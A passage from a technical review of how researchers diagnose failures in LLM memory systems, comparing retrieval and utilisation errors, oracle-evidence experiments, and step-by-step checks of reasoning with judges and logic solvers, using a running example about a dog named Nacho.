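The model's error about Nacho's trip upstairs would be a utilisation failure, since the model had the balcony memory and nothing in that memory rules out a dog using the stairs. Retrieval failures affected 11.4% to 46.3% of all questions, utilisation failures 3.9% to 8.1%, and hallucinations 0.4% to 1.4%.

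Yuan and colleagues describe the utilisation failure rate as stable, and it is even more stable when measured only on questions that were not retrieval failures. When the system stored raw conversation and searched it by keyword, 35.3% of questions were retrieval failures and 5.1% were utilisation failures. A search that combined keywords with similarity cut retrieval failures to 11.4%, while utilisation failures rose to 6.2%. Among the remaining questions, however, the utilisation failure rate fell from 7.9% to 7.0%, so the model was no worse at using its memories. Utilisation failures also grew from about an eighth of all wrong answers to a third, so they matter more as search improves.

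Yuan and colleagues also compared their judge's labels with people's on 200 wrong answers, a measurement missing from *MemFail*. Of the 39 answers that people called utilisation failures, the judge agreed on 23 and called the other 16 retrieval failures. It made the opposite mistake 7 times. (They report 85% agreement overall, though their table adds up to 88%.) These errors only partly cancel out, so the judge makes utilisation failures look rarer than they are. Yuan and colleagues note that people often find the boundary between the two kinds of failure ambiguous too.

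### Why the rates can't be compared

The three studies count different things, so their figures (close to zero, 4% to 8%, and up to 24%) can't be compared as rates of reasoning failure.

| | Garg and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as retrieved | The needed fact is recoverable from the returned memories | The system returned the gold message | At least one returned memory is relevant |
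| A detail lost during storage | Storage or summary failure | No category of its own | Retrieval failure |
| What gets a label | Each needed fact | Each answerable question | Each question |
| Failures after retrieval | "Rare", except on one dataset | 7–24% | 3.9–8.1%, plus 0.4–1.4% hallucinations |

The same answer can be classed as a retrieval failure or a utilisation failure, depending on the test for retrieval. In one question from *GroupMemBench*, a compliance officer asks which teams need to agree on formatting rules. The officer's own earlier message names Finance and Data Engineering. One memory system, HippoRAG, did not retrieve that message but returned three similar requests from other people. Two of them named both teams, and the third named Finance and "Engineering". The model merged the lists and added quality assurance and the owners of the report templates. Yang and colleagues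 class this as a retrieval failure because the gold message was missing. Yuan and colleagues count a memory as relevant if it could directly help produce the correct answer. A message naming the right two teams might well qualify, which would make the same answer a utilisation failure.

A looser test for retrieval counts more errors as reasoning failures in other ways too. If a question needs two facts and the system returns only one, a wrong answer is a utilisation failure under Yuan and colleagues' definition, even though good reasoning could not have supplied the other fact. *MemFail* would classify the missing fact as a retrieval failure.

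The questions also differ between studies. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if a retrieval-based system had failed to answer it, and revised it if the system succeeded, so their high failure rates are partly a result of how they selected questions. The other two studies both used GPT-5-mini to answer questions, so their different rates must come from the questions, the memory systems and the definitions.

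The most useful figure for the answering model would be its error rate on questions where it had everything it needed. None of the three gives this rate in a form that allows a fair comparison.

Failures after retrieval can account for a large share of errors. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests whether agents use stored details when they call software tools. Stronger memory systems had fewer cases where the evidence was missing and more where the agent had it but didn't use it, though missing evidence was still the largest category. *Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026) cites an audit of seven agents in which two retrieved 82% to 89% of the evidence but still got 87% to 95% of questions wrong after retrieval had succeeded. The auditors blamed the underlying models' inability to reason over the retrieved evidence.

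*Retrieved but Not Delivered* also audits a small model that had to pick a remembered item out of several. It adds a check that the other schemes lack. After confirming that the right item was in the prompt, it looks at whether the model's reasoning trace described that item correctly. In about 94% of the failures where the right item was in the prompt, the trace named the right object and colour, but the model then picked a different item. These errors occurred at the final selection step, which a single label for everything after retrieval would not have shown.

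## Finding the cause by changing what the model is given

To learn whether a better memory would have changed a wrong answer, an experimenter has to supply one and ask the question again. This usually means putting the correct evidence, called oracle evidence, into the prompt by hand so that retrieval cannot fail. If the model then answers correctly, the original error arose somewhere before the reasoning; otherwise, it arose in the reasoning.

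### What a repaired answer shows

This logic is mostly sound, but a repaired answer doesn't prove that the model reasoned well the first time. Suppose the model answers "no" about Nacho once the prompt says that he barks "only when" he is on the balcony. The new wording fixed the answer, but "usually" never justified "probably", so a more careful model would have avoided the mistake even with the poorer memory. An engineer could fix the case by improving either the memory or the model's reasoning.

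An answer that stays wrong even when the model is given all the evidence may not be the result of bad inference. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions from LongMemEval, along with all the evidence for each. The model failed 36. LLM judges from two model families agreed that 16 of these were "state drift", in which the model acts on an outdated version of a fact although the current version is in the prompt. Human annotators found drift less often, so 16 is probably too high. Nine other failures were correct answers in the wrong format. Only one was labeled a reasoning failure, because Fan and colleagues use that label only when the model's trace picks up the current value and then goes wrong. The drift cases would also be reasoning failures under *MemFail*'s definition.

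In one run reported in *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026), questions about time accounted for 14 of the 27 wrong answers that the model gave despite having the evidence.

Models nearly always make some errors even when given perfect evidence. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) collects several such results. The best model on LongMemEval scored 92.4% when its prompt contained only the relevant conversations. On AMemGym, where the experimenters state the user's current situation outright, 17 models scored between 81.6% and 96.5%.

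### Recalling an allergy and planning a picnic

*Know It, Act on It*, by Feng, Ma and Chersoni, first tests whether the system remembered a fact about the user. Suppose a user asks an assistant to polish an email that mentions frequent sneezing and moves a meeting from the park to a tea house. Weeks later, the researchers ask two questions in separate sessions, so neither can influence the other. The Know test asks directly, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning allergies.

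GPT-5 judges both. For the Act test, it compares the plan with one from the same model without memory, and passes the plan only if the allergy seems to have influenced it. GPT-5 is not blinded to which plan came from the system with memory, which could bias its verdicts, but a blinded judge gave the same verdict in 95% of 200 cases.

The researchers tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users, counting health conditions and emotional difficulties as preferences. They wrote each preference into the conversations in three ways: stated outright, mentioned in passing, or implied by the user's behaviour. Without the conversations, the models answered fewer than 3% of the Know questions correctly, so a correct answer is good evidence that a system remembered the preference.

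The main measure is the share of remembered preferences that the system also acted on:

utilisation rate = N(passed Know and Act) / N(passed Know)

GPT-4o-mini had an average rate of 16.3% with the whole history in its prompt and 54.6% with Mem0 as its memory system. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history, acted on about two-thirds of what it remembered. It passed the Know test for 99.3% of the preferences users had stated outright, so very few of its failures on those preferences were due to forgetting.

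Health preferences had the lowest utilisation rate on average. Emotional preferences had the second lowest, even though systems recalled them best. Feng and colleagues suggest that these preferences take more reasoning to apply, since a model has to work out what a pollen allergy means for a picnic but can use a liking for Thai food directly to choose a restaurant.

#### Two oracle runs

In 722 cases, Mem0 recalled a user's preference but failed to act on it. Feng and colleagues repeated the Act test on these cases with GPT-4o-mini answering and oracle evidence inserted. One run used the conversation in which the preference had come up, and the other used a direct statement of the preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". They classified a case as a retrieval failure if the conversation corrected the answer, a comprehension failure if only the direct statement did, and an application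 failure if neither did.

| How the user expressed it | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Implied by behaviour | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| Total | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

The percentages correspond to 222, 383 and 117 cases, which add up to 722. *Know It, Act on It* concludes that comprehension is the main problem.

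That conclusion is less certain than it looks in the table, because Mem0 normally gives the answering model short extracted facts, not whole conversations. Suppose Mem0 had stored "User has a pollen allergy" but failed to return this entry for the picnic question. That would be a retrieval failure. In the oracle run, the model gets the chat about the email instead, misses the hint about sneezing, and fails again. Giving it the bare preference then fixes the answer, so the case is counted as a comprehension failure. Mem0 had passed the Know test in all 722 cases, so it had usually stored something usable. Retrieval failures could therefore make up as much as 83.8% of the cases.

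An extra condition would settle this. *SubtleMemory* (2026), a benchmark for telling similar memories apart, includes a "Perfect Retrieval" setting, in which the answering model receives the entries the memory system wrote from the relevant conversations. If the model does better with the original conversations than with those entries, the system lost information while writing. If it does better with those entries than with the system's own search results, the problem is in the search. To test Mem0 this way, the experimenter would give the model Mem0's own note about the allergy and ask about the picnic again.

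*DocScope* (2026), a test on long documents, offers some support for the comprehension finding. It gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the right pages, then the right regions of those pages, and finally the relevant facts. The facts produced the largest gain in accuracy for every model, while the regions added little. Models seem to have trouble getting facts out of a text even when given the right part of it.

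#### Ignoring a fact and adding a step

In the 117 application failures, the prompt included the preference, but the judge found no sign of it in the answer. In the Nacho case, the model did use the balcony rule, but then added a step.

The Act test could easily miss an error of that kind. For example, a model planning a picnic might recommend a flowering meadow and add, "Your pollen allergy should have cleared up by then." The plan might pass because the allergy clearly shaped it, even though the model invented the recovery. The utilisation rate is therefore a poor measure of how often models add unsupported steps.

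### Replacing one stage at a time

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang and colleagues extended the method to every stage of a memory system. Their system, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, wrongly answered 467 of 1,711 questions about long conversations containing text and images. They replaced each stage's output with a correct one and checked whether this made the answer correct. They traced 394 of the failures to a stage but could not trace the other 73. Of the 394, 34% began in retrieval, 18% when the system wrote the memory, 10% when it updated one, and the remaining 38% in the answering model.

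They also tried having a model read the log, which takes less computation. For 215 failures of a larger system, the model was given the whole record of how that system had built and searched its memory, and had to name the faulty stage in a single call. It named the answering stage 74% of the time. Acting on its diagnoses repaired 32% of the failures (not counting yes/no questions), barely more than the 31% repaired by simply answering again step by step. An early version that checked one stage at a time repaired 60%.

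The finished version also works without knowing the right answer, or even whether its answer was wrong. The model lists up to four facts that the question needs and then works backwards:

1. It points to a retrieved record that states each fact. If the records state all the facts but these lead to a different answer, the answering stage is at fault.
2. It looks for missing facts among records that the search ranked too low to return. A fact found there means that retrieval failed.
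3. It looks in earlier versions of the records. A fact found only there means that an update lost it.
4. If no version states the fact correctly, the error arose when the system wrote the memory.

The system accepts a diagnosis only if the evidence it cites is in memory, so the model can't support a conclusion with invented evidence. In one case, a user had asked how much a warehouse near an airport could shorten delivery times. The model answered "by a significant amount", which was the wording in memory. When the model reviewed its answer, it found no error because the answer matched the record. The separate check detected that the record didn't include an amount, and the system recovered the figure of 20–40% from the conversation.

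MemDoctor corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but made 44 of the 1,244 right ones wrong. Its rule does not help when memory is consistently wrong. After Jiang and colleagues planted false values, the model initially detected no error in two-thirds of the resulting wrong answers.

Whether the rule catches Nacho's trip upstairs, which no record mentions, depends on which facts the model lists as necessary. If it lists where Nacho performs and where he is now, it can confirm both and trace the error to the answer. If it lists "Nacho will go upstairs", it won't find this in any record, and the procedure will wrongly trace the error to the memory system, which had no such event to record. Something similar did happen when questions asked for a total across several conversations. The model often listed the total itself as a necessary fact. No record contained the total, and 18 of 22 such diagnoses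 traced the error to the writing stage.

### Running the counterfactual

Claiming that an agent failed because of a particular memory implies that it would have done better with a different one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers who make such claims should test them by running the agent with a changed history. Someone reading a finished log can't tell whether something caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. The experimenter should freeze the agent partway through its task, change only the part of its history that supposedly caused the failure, and let it continue.

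They name four changes an experimenter can make: repairing errors in the history, attributing the same text to a different source, substituting harmless text of the same length, and inserting an error. They cite an experiment on attribution in which other researchers moved identical wrong claims between a model's own thoughts and text from a user, a tool or a memory. Moving the claims changed the rate at which models explicitly corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points. An experimenter who replaces a memory should therefore keep its label and its place in the prompt the same.

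Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want experimenters to measure whether the restored agent behaves like the original. In their own test, which used a fixed program instead of a language model, they saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

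For a question like the one about Nacho, the prompt is the only state to restore, and anyone with *MemFail*'s template can rebuild it. The remaining randomness is in the model's output, and an outsider often can't control it if the model runs on a company's servers. The practical solution is to compare many answers to one prompt with many answers to another.

### When the fact is in the model's weights

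Choosing a safe dish for the birthday dinner required knowing that satay sauce contains peanuts, a fact that no memory system had stored. An experimenter can't easily remove such a fact from a model's weights, but can test for it with a separate question. If the model correctly identifies both the peanuts in satay and the allergy but still suggests satay, it has failed to combine the two facts.

Press and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3 models in 2022. The models often answered both parts of a two-step question correctly but got the whole question wrong. They called this the compositionality gap:

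gap = N(both parts right, whole wrong) / N(both parts right)

This is the same kind of calculation as the utilisation rate, except that it counts the failures.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the test with newer models and more tasks. One task goes from a book to its author to the author's year of birth. A model might correctly answer that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, but fail when asked for the birth year of the book's author. Across four tasks, the gap was 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% in the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. These models are now old, so current gaps may be much smaller.

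A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't show that the model took both steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the result of the first step in one model's internal activity. The English opposite showed up clearly when the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, but they found no sign of the director's name when it gave the birth year of a film's director, so it seemed to go straight from the film to the year.

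A wrong answer to the question about satay is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the fact or may hold it without being able to produce it. To separate these possibilities, Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion collect eight answers to each question. A model passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks that recreate the passage where the fact appeared. It counts as known only if the model passes all four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. For example, two questions ask where Oasis played their first gig, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

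Calderon and colleagues test models with and without intermediate reasoning and sort facts into five profiles: the model lacks the fact, has it encoded but never recalls it, recalls it directly, recalls it only after reasoning, or works it out from other facts. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that weren't encoded. Since each question needed only one fact, reasoning probably helped the models recall facts they had already encoded.

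Part of the difference between encoded and known comes from the definitions, because passing either of two tests is easier than passing all four. But comparing facts from popular and obscure Wikipedia pages supports the distinction. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages but only 63.3% of those from obscure ones. An experimenter should therefore ask about satay in several ways before concluding that a model lacks information about its ingredients.

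### An experiment for the barking dog

The published Nacho case is a single answer to a single prompt. A small experiment could show much more about why the model sent him upstairs. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) offers a close precedent. It compares answers given no evidence, the full text, retrieved passages and oracle evidence, while keeping the instructions and the scoring the same. For Nacho, four conditions would do:

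- **No memory:** the prompt contains only the question.
- **Retrieved text:** the prompt contains the two entries that *MemFail* published, including the one with "usually".
- **Original sentence:** the prompt contains the rule that Nacho performs "only when" he is on the balcony.
- **Original sentence, fixed position:** the prompt contains the same rule, and the question adds that he stays downstairs.

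The last condition adds the premise missing from the original question, so "no" now follows logically without the default assumption that he won't move.

The experimenter would send each prompt to gpt-5-mini 100 times. Raters who don't know which prompt produced each answer would then record whether the answer predicts the routine and whether it relies on a trip upstairs. They need to record these separately because "Not unless he goes upstairs" mentions the trip but isn't a mistake.

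The table shows what different results would suggest. "High" means that the model often predicts the routine.

| No memory | Retrieved text | Original sentence | Fixed position | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low | Low | Something in the retrieved text caused the error |
| Low | High | High | Low | The model accepts the rule but assumes that Nacho will move |
| Low | High | High | High | The model doesn't apply the rule even when "no" follows from it |
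| High | High | Low | Low | The question invites the error, and the retrieved text doesn't correct it |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | The published answer was unusual |

The no-memory condition is important because the question itself mentions "his upstairs balcony barking routine", which implies that Nacho has one. If the model answers "probably" without any memories, the retrieved text may not have caused the error.

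If the second pattern appears, the experimenter could also ask the model, in a fresh session, how many times in 100 such deliveries Nacho would go upstairs. If the model answers 20 but still predicts that he will go upstairs, it isn't using its own estimate. If it answers 80, its prediction is consistent with its estimate, but it has no evidence for that estimate.

#### Oracle text is also shorter and clearer

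Replacing the retrieved text with the original sentence restores "only", but it also removes the profile describing Nacho's love of high places and barking, which might suggest a motive for going upstairs. The one-word edit proposed earlier would separate these effects because it leaves the profile in place.

Length is a bigger problem in studies of long conversations. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that the performance of five models fell by 13.9% to 85% as their inputs grew, even when they could retrieve everything relevant. Oracle evidence may therefore repair an answer just because it shortens the prompt. Adding harmless text until the prompts are equally long would control for this.

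A retrieved passage may include useful text around the key sentence, so oracle evidence isn't always the best input a model could receive. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* therefore treats the oracle score as a reference point that other conditions can sometimes beat.

#### Single runs are noisy

Suppose the model predicts the routine half the time, whatever its prompt says about the balcony. If an experimenter runs each of two prompts once, there is a 25% chance that the first answer will be wrong and the second right, which would look as if the second prompt had fixed the error. If the experimenter starts from a known failure, a rerun has a 50% chance of giving the right answer even with the same prompt.

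Chance changes also occur in real experiments. Jiang and colleagues planted errors in memories, then examined 267 answers that had become wrong. Restoring the missing fact corrected 209 of them. Another 55 either were chance changes or also went wrong after a harmless edit that only reordered sentences.

Setting a model's temperature to zero should make it choose the most likely word each time, but its results can still vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each of its set-ups ten times and found that scores varied at temperature zero, sometimes by more than at a higher setting. If wrong predictions fall from 60% to 40% with 100 runs per prompt, the margin of error on that fall is about 14 percentage points. With 10 runs per prompt, the margin is about 43 points, so the fall could easily be chance.

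Even 1,000 runs would show only how the model answers this one question. To learn how the model reasons in general, the experimenter would need to test many rules of the same kind. It would help to include some that the character can satisfy at will, as Nacho can by climbing the stairs, and others that no one can, such as Eldra's autumn in March.

#### Two causes can interact

A vague memory and a readiness to invent events may do more harm together than separately. This could be measured by comparing separate repairs with a joint one, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *When Errors Become Memories*. In 144 conversations, they planted an error in an assistant's reply that could spread through the assistant's memory, or through the user's next question if the user took the error for granted. Repairing the question removed 27.5% of the remaining error, repairing the memory removed 70.2%,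 and repairing both removed 98.3%. The separate effects nearly add up to the joint one, so the two repairs worked almost independently in this case.

Nacho's case might be different, and the four conditions can't show whether it is, because they never combine the retrieved text with a fixed position. Adding that combination gives every pairing of the two possible causes. In the formula that Xiao and colleagues use, the interaction is:

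interaction = Y(both) − Y(only the first) − Y(only the second) + Y(neither)

Here Y is the percentage of answers that predict the routine. The first cause is the retrieved text, and the second is that the question leaves Nacho's position open. Suppose the model predicts the routine in 60% of answers when both causes are present, 10% with only the retrieved text, 30% with only the open position, and 5% with neither. The interaction is 60 − 10 − 30 + 5, or 25 percentage points. Replacing the retrieved text with the original sentence would then remove 30 points of error if Nacho's position is open, but only 5 if the question fixes it, so no single figure could describe how much of the error is due to the retrieved text.

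## Checking each written step against the evidence

Changing the evidence can show what a wrong answer depended on, but finding which part was wrong requires checking what the model wrote. In step-level checking, an evaluator splits the answer, or the reasoning trace behind it, into separate claims and checks whether the evidence states or implies each one.

### The barking-dog answer, claim by claim

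The model's answer about Nacho is one sentence long, but it makes or relies on eight claims.

| | Claim | Does the evidence state it? | If not, does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nacho has a barking routine that he performs on the balcony | Yes, in the memories | |
| 2 | He often goes up to the balcony to start it | No | No. He must get up there somehow, but no memory has him going up in order to bark |
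| 3 | The delivery person is at the gate | Yes, in the question | |
| 4 | A delivery person is someone he would bark at | No. The memories mention "passersby" | Yes, if a caller at the gate counts as one |
| 5 | He is likely to trot upstairs | No | No |
| 6 | Once upstairs, he is likely to perform | No | More or less, since he has a practised routine for passersby and usually begins it there |
| 7 | If not, he will at least bark from the door | No | Plausible for a loud, alert dog, but it doesn't answer the question |
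| 8 | So he will probably start the routine | No | Only if claim 5 is true |

Claim 2, the invented habit, and claim 5, the trip upstairs, are unsupported. The conclusion depends on claim 5, so claim 5 is the error that matters. Claim 2 makes claim 5 seem likely. An evaluator who stopped at the first unsupported claim would report claim 2 and might miss claim 5.

The answer key would fail the same check against the retrieved memories, because they lack the word "only". The evaluator therefore needs to decide beforehand which text counts as evidence. Checking against the retrieved memories shows whether the model used only the information it had, while the original conversation is needed to check whether its claims match what the user said.

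### REVEAL

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) describes REVEAL, an early dataset for this kind of checking, built from 1,002 answers by three language models. Annotators labelled each of the 3,360 steps in these answers. A step that states a fact needs support from a source, while a step that makes an inference only has to follow from earlier steps. In one example, a model gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has the larger population. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion still counts as logically correct because it follows from the stated figures. Annotators judged factual support and logic in separate tasks so that one judgement wouldn't interfere with the other.

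In 77.3% of the answers, at least one step lacked full support, and 18.5% contained a logical error. The first figure probably makes the models look worse than they were. They answered from what they learned in training, and Jacovi and colleagues searched Wikipedia for evidence afterwards, so a true step could lack support because the search missed the right page.

Language models of the time judged answers better when they checked them step by step. PaLM-2-L, for example, scored 61.9 out of 100 when it judged whole answers at once and 76.4 when it combined its judgments of the individual steps.

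### GRACE

Pham and colleagues give the model all the evidence before it answers, so a failed search can't explain its errors. They call a step context-faithful if the evidence directly supports it or if it can be validly deduced from the evidence, for example by combining two passages or applying a stated rule.

GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and eight open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters wrote the traces, about 160,000 in total with over 640,000 steps. Two of the four source datasets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, contain questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The other two, ReClor and LogiQA, come from reasoning exams.

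#### Eight kinds of unfaithful step

Pham and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, write a free-form description of what was wrong with each faulty step in a sample, to avoid imposing a list of errors in advance. The model flagged more than 30,000 steps. Software grouped similar descriptions into 138 clusters, leaving out the 14% that didn't fit any cluster, and the researchers merged the clusters by hand into eight categories. They divided the categories into two tracks because nearly all the errors on exam questions were errors of inference, while nearly all those on Wikipedia questions were errors in handling evidence.

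| Track | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to influence laws; the step calls the *inability* to unite necessary |
| Inference | Wrong argument reading | The step makes Napoleon a member of the alliance that was fighting him |
| Inference | Rule violation | Berto does not go to Canada; the step sends him there |
| Inference | Overreaching claim | "Almost all" advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas; the step says "every" |
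| Grounding | Groundedness violation | No passage says where a film director died; the step settles on Rome |
| Grounding | Contradiction | The French won the Battle of Borodino; the step says the Russians did |
| Grounding | Confusion | The step gives Finland the Dutch word for a type of college |
| Grounding | Evidence neglect | A passage says when a building went up; the step says the date is missing |

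Groundedness violations made up 46.2% of the grounding errors in the final test set. On the inference track, overreaching claims and wrong argument readings each made up 34.4%. When Gemma-4-31B wrote the critiques instead, the process produced the same eight categories. This is reassuring, though people did the final merging both times and may have had the first list in mind.

The film director example is the closest match to Nacho's. The model identified that the passages didn't give Mario Bava's place of death. It then inferred that the question implied Rome, because the film was Italian and the only Polish embassy mentioned was there. Like Nacho's trip upstairs, the invented step supplied what was needed to reach an answer. Nacho's trip would also be a groundedness violation, which covers inferences beyond the evidence. On the inference track, it would be an overreaching claim. A judge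 sees only one track's categories, so the label would depend on which track the question was on.

Pham and colleagues might have excluded the question about Nacho from GRACE, because the answer "no" assumes that Nacho stays where he is. They filtered out exam questions whose answers needed something outside the passage, such as an unstated assumption. This filter removed 65% of the ReClor questions and, together with a minimum passage length, 52% of the LogiQA questions. GRACE therefore provides little evidence about when a model may rely on such default assumptions.

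#### Right answers with unfaithful steps

Four annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 traces for GRACE's test set. Two of them worked on each trace, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 on whether a step was faithful and 0.75 on its category. In REVEAL, agreement was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic, but on a different measure, Krippendorff's alpha. GRACE's annotators could set unsuitable traces aside first, which would have raised agreement, and having a fixed body of evidence to check against probably helped too.

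Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The share of unfaithful steps was 29.4% on LogiQA, 30.8% on ReClor, 44.0% on MuSiQue and 49.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These rates are not typical, because Pham and colleagues built the test set from traces on which three LLM judges had disagreed. In the full collection, all three judges agreed on the faithfulness of 79.2% of steps.

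Sometimes the answer is right because the model corrects itself. One exam question states that selling an item you know to be defective, while calling it sound, is fraud. Wilton sold a bicycle with bad brakes and called it sound, but knew very little about its condition. In its first step, the model says that the case fits the principle. In the second, it notices that Wilton didn't know about the brakes, and it then chooses the right option. The first step is unfaithful, but the answer doesn't depend on it. GRACE's labels don't record whether the answer depends on a step, so they don't distinguish a harmless error like this one from the error about Nacho's trip, which decided the answer.

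#### How well models find the errors

Pham and colleagues score automatic checkers by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged steps that are really unfaithful) with recall R (the share of unfaithful steps that the checker flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Checker | Finding unfaithful steps | Naming the category |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
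| Qwen3-4B, trained on GRACE | 68.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 26.9 |

These checkers are no longer the newest, and the test set is deliberately hard. It may also be slightly unfair to Gemma and Qwen models, because it was defined by cases where three judges from those families disagreed about whether a step was faithful, and at least one judge must have been wrong in each case.

Listing the error categories in the prompt helped models find errors as well as name them. Without the list, Gemma's score for finding unfaithful steps fell from 77.5 to 68.8.

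#### Training on faithful steps

Pham and colleagues also used GRACE in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One version of the score rewarded only the final answer. The other added the share of steps that a small checker, trained on GRACE, accepted as faithful:

step reward = (number of steps accepted) / (number of steps written)

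Rewarding only the answer made the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, more accurate but lowered its share of faithful steps from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding the step reward raised that share to 74.6%. The gain was much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose share fell from 78.3% to 76.1% with the answer reward alone and rose to 79.1% with both. Adding the step reward also improved answers. On the Wikipedia questions, the larger model scored 60.2 with the answer reward alone and 63.5 with both.

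The faithfulness figures are somewhat circular. Gemma and Qwen judges labeled the small checker's training data, and models from the same two families then measured the result. Part of the gain may come from the trained models learning to write steps that such judges accept. The improvement in the answers is stronger evidence, because no judge graded them.

The step reward also gives every step equal weight. If an answer about Nacho has six steps and only the trip upstairs is unsupported, the reward is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding four true but useless steps about his breed and his treats raises it to 9/10, even though the answer still includes the trip.

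### Checking steps with a logic solver

LLM judges make mistakes, so some researchers hand part of the work to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang et al., 2026) does this while the model is still writing. For each step, the model must list the premises it uses, any unstated assumptions, and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formulas, and the solver, Z3, checks whether the premises and assumptions can all be true together with the negation of the conclusion. If they can't, the conclusion follows.

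The premises are the balcony rule, the fact that Nacho is downstairs, and the assumption that downstairs is not the balcony. To check the conclusion "Nacho is not barking now", Z3 adds "Nacho is barking now" to these premises. This produces a contradiction, so Z3 verifies the step. The step "Nacho will bark in a minute" fails because adding "Nacho will not bark in a minute" produces no contradiction.

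Each step receives a score:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the evidence and the assumptions are acceptable, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or can't read the translation, and somewhere in between if the solver can't decide. If the score is below 0.8 or the running average is below 0.5, the system prompts the model to rewrite the step, with feedback on what went wrong. After two unsuccessful attempts, it keeps the best version and moves on, so a finished answer can still contain steps that failed.

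Hu, Yang and colleagues tested seven models on eight reasoning benchmarks. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of questions with a correct answer and every step verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%, and accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of fully verified correct answers rose from 9.2% to 32.8%, but accuracy rose only from 55.1% to 56.8%. A large gain in verified steps is partly a result of the design, since the system keeps rewriting steps until they pass a check and the same kind of check then measures the result. Accuracy is a more independent test, and for most models it improved by no more than a few points. On LogiQA, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 54.6%.

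An unverified step may still be valid. The translation may have failed, or the reasoning may be beyond what the solver can decide. One model was rated 100% unverified on a science benchmark because it gave answers without writing any steps.

#### The assumption that lets the dog upstairs

The solver could still accept Nacho's trip if the model listed "Nacho will go upstairs and bark" as an assumption, because the prediction would then follow. Catching the unsupported step would depend on the fidelity check, which uses another call to GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The model's instructions allow assumptions only to link different wordings, such as synonyms, and the judge's prompt includes an example of an assumption rejected because the context doesn't support it. But Hu, Yang and colleagues also tell the judge to be lenient and flag only direct conflicts, and nothing in the memories conflicts with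 Nacho going upstairs.

When a step doesn't follow, the system in *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) prompts a language model for a premise that would make it follow, either from the source or from common sense. In one example, a trace includes the step that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. The system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The solver checks that new premises don't contradict what the system has already accepted and that the step now follows. An LLM judge can then assess whether the premises are acceptable.

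For Nacho, the system would have to write a premise such as "Nacho goes upstairs when someone comes to the gate". The solver would accept this premise, but because it is written down, a person or a judge can reject it.

#### What the translation loses

The formulas these systems use can't easily express "usually" or "probably". If the translator turns "Nacho usually begins on the balcony" into a rule about every performance, it produces Bark → Balcony, which is the original "only when". The solver would then verify the answer "no", even though the memory doesn't justify it, and nobody would see that the translation had corrected the memory. If the translator turns "likely to trot upstairs" into "goes upstairs", it makes the model's claim stronger than it was. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists translating a possibility as a fact among the errors a judge of translations should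 look for.

Inconsistent names cause simpler failures. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that a solver treats "like" and "likes" as unrelated if the translator uses both. It also points out that translators sometimes invent premises.

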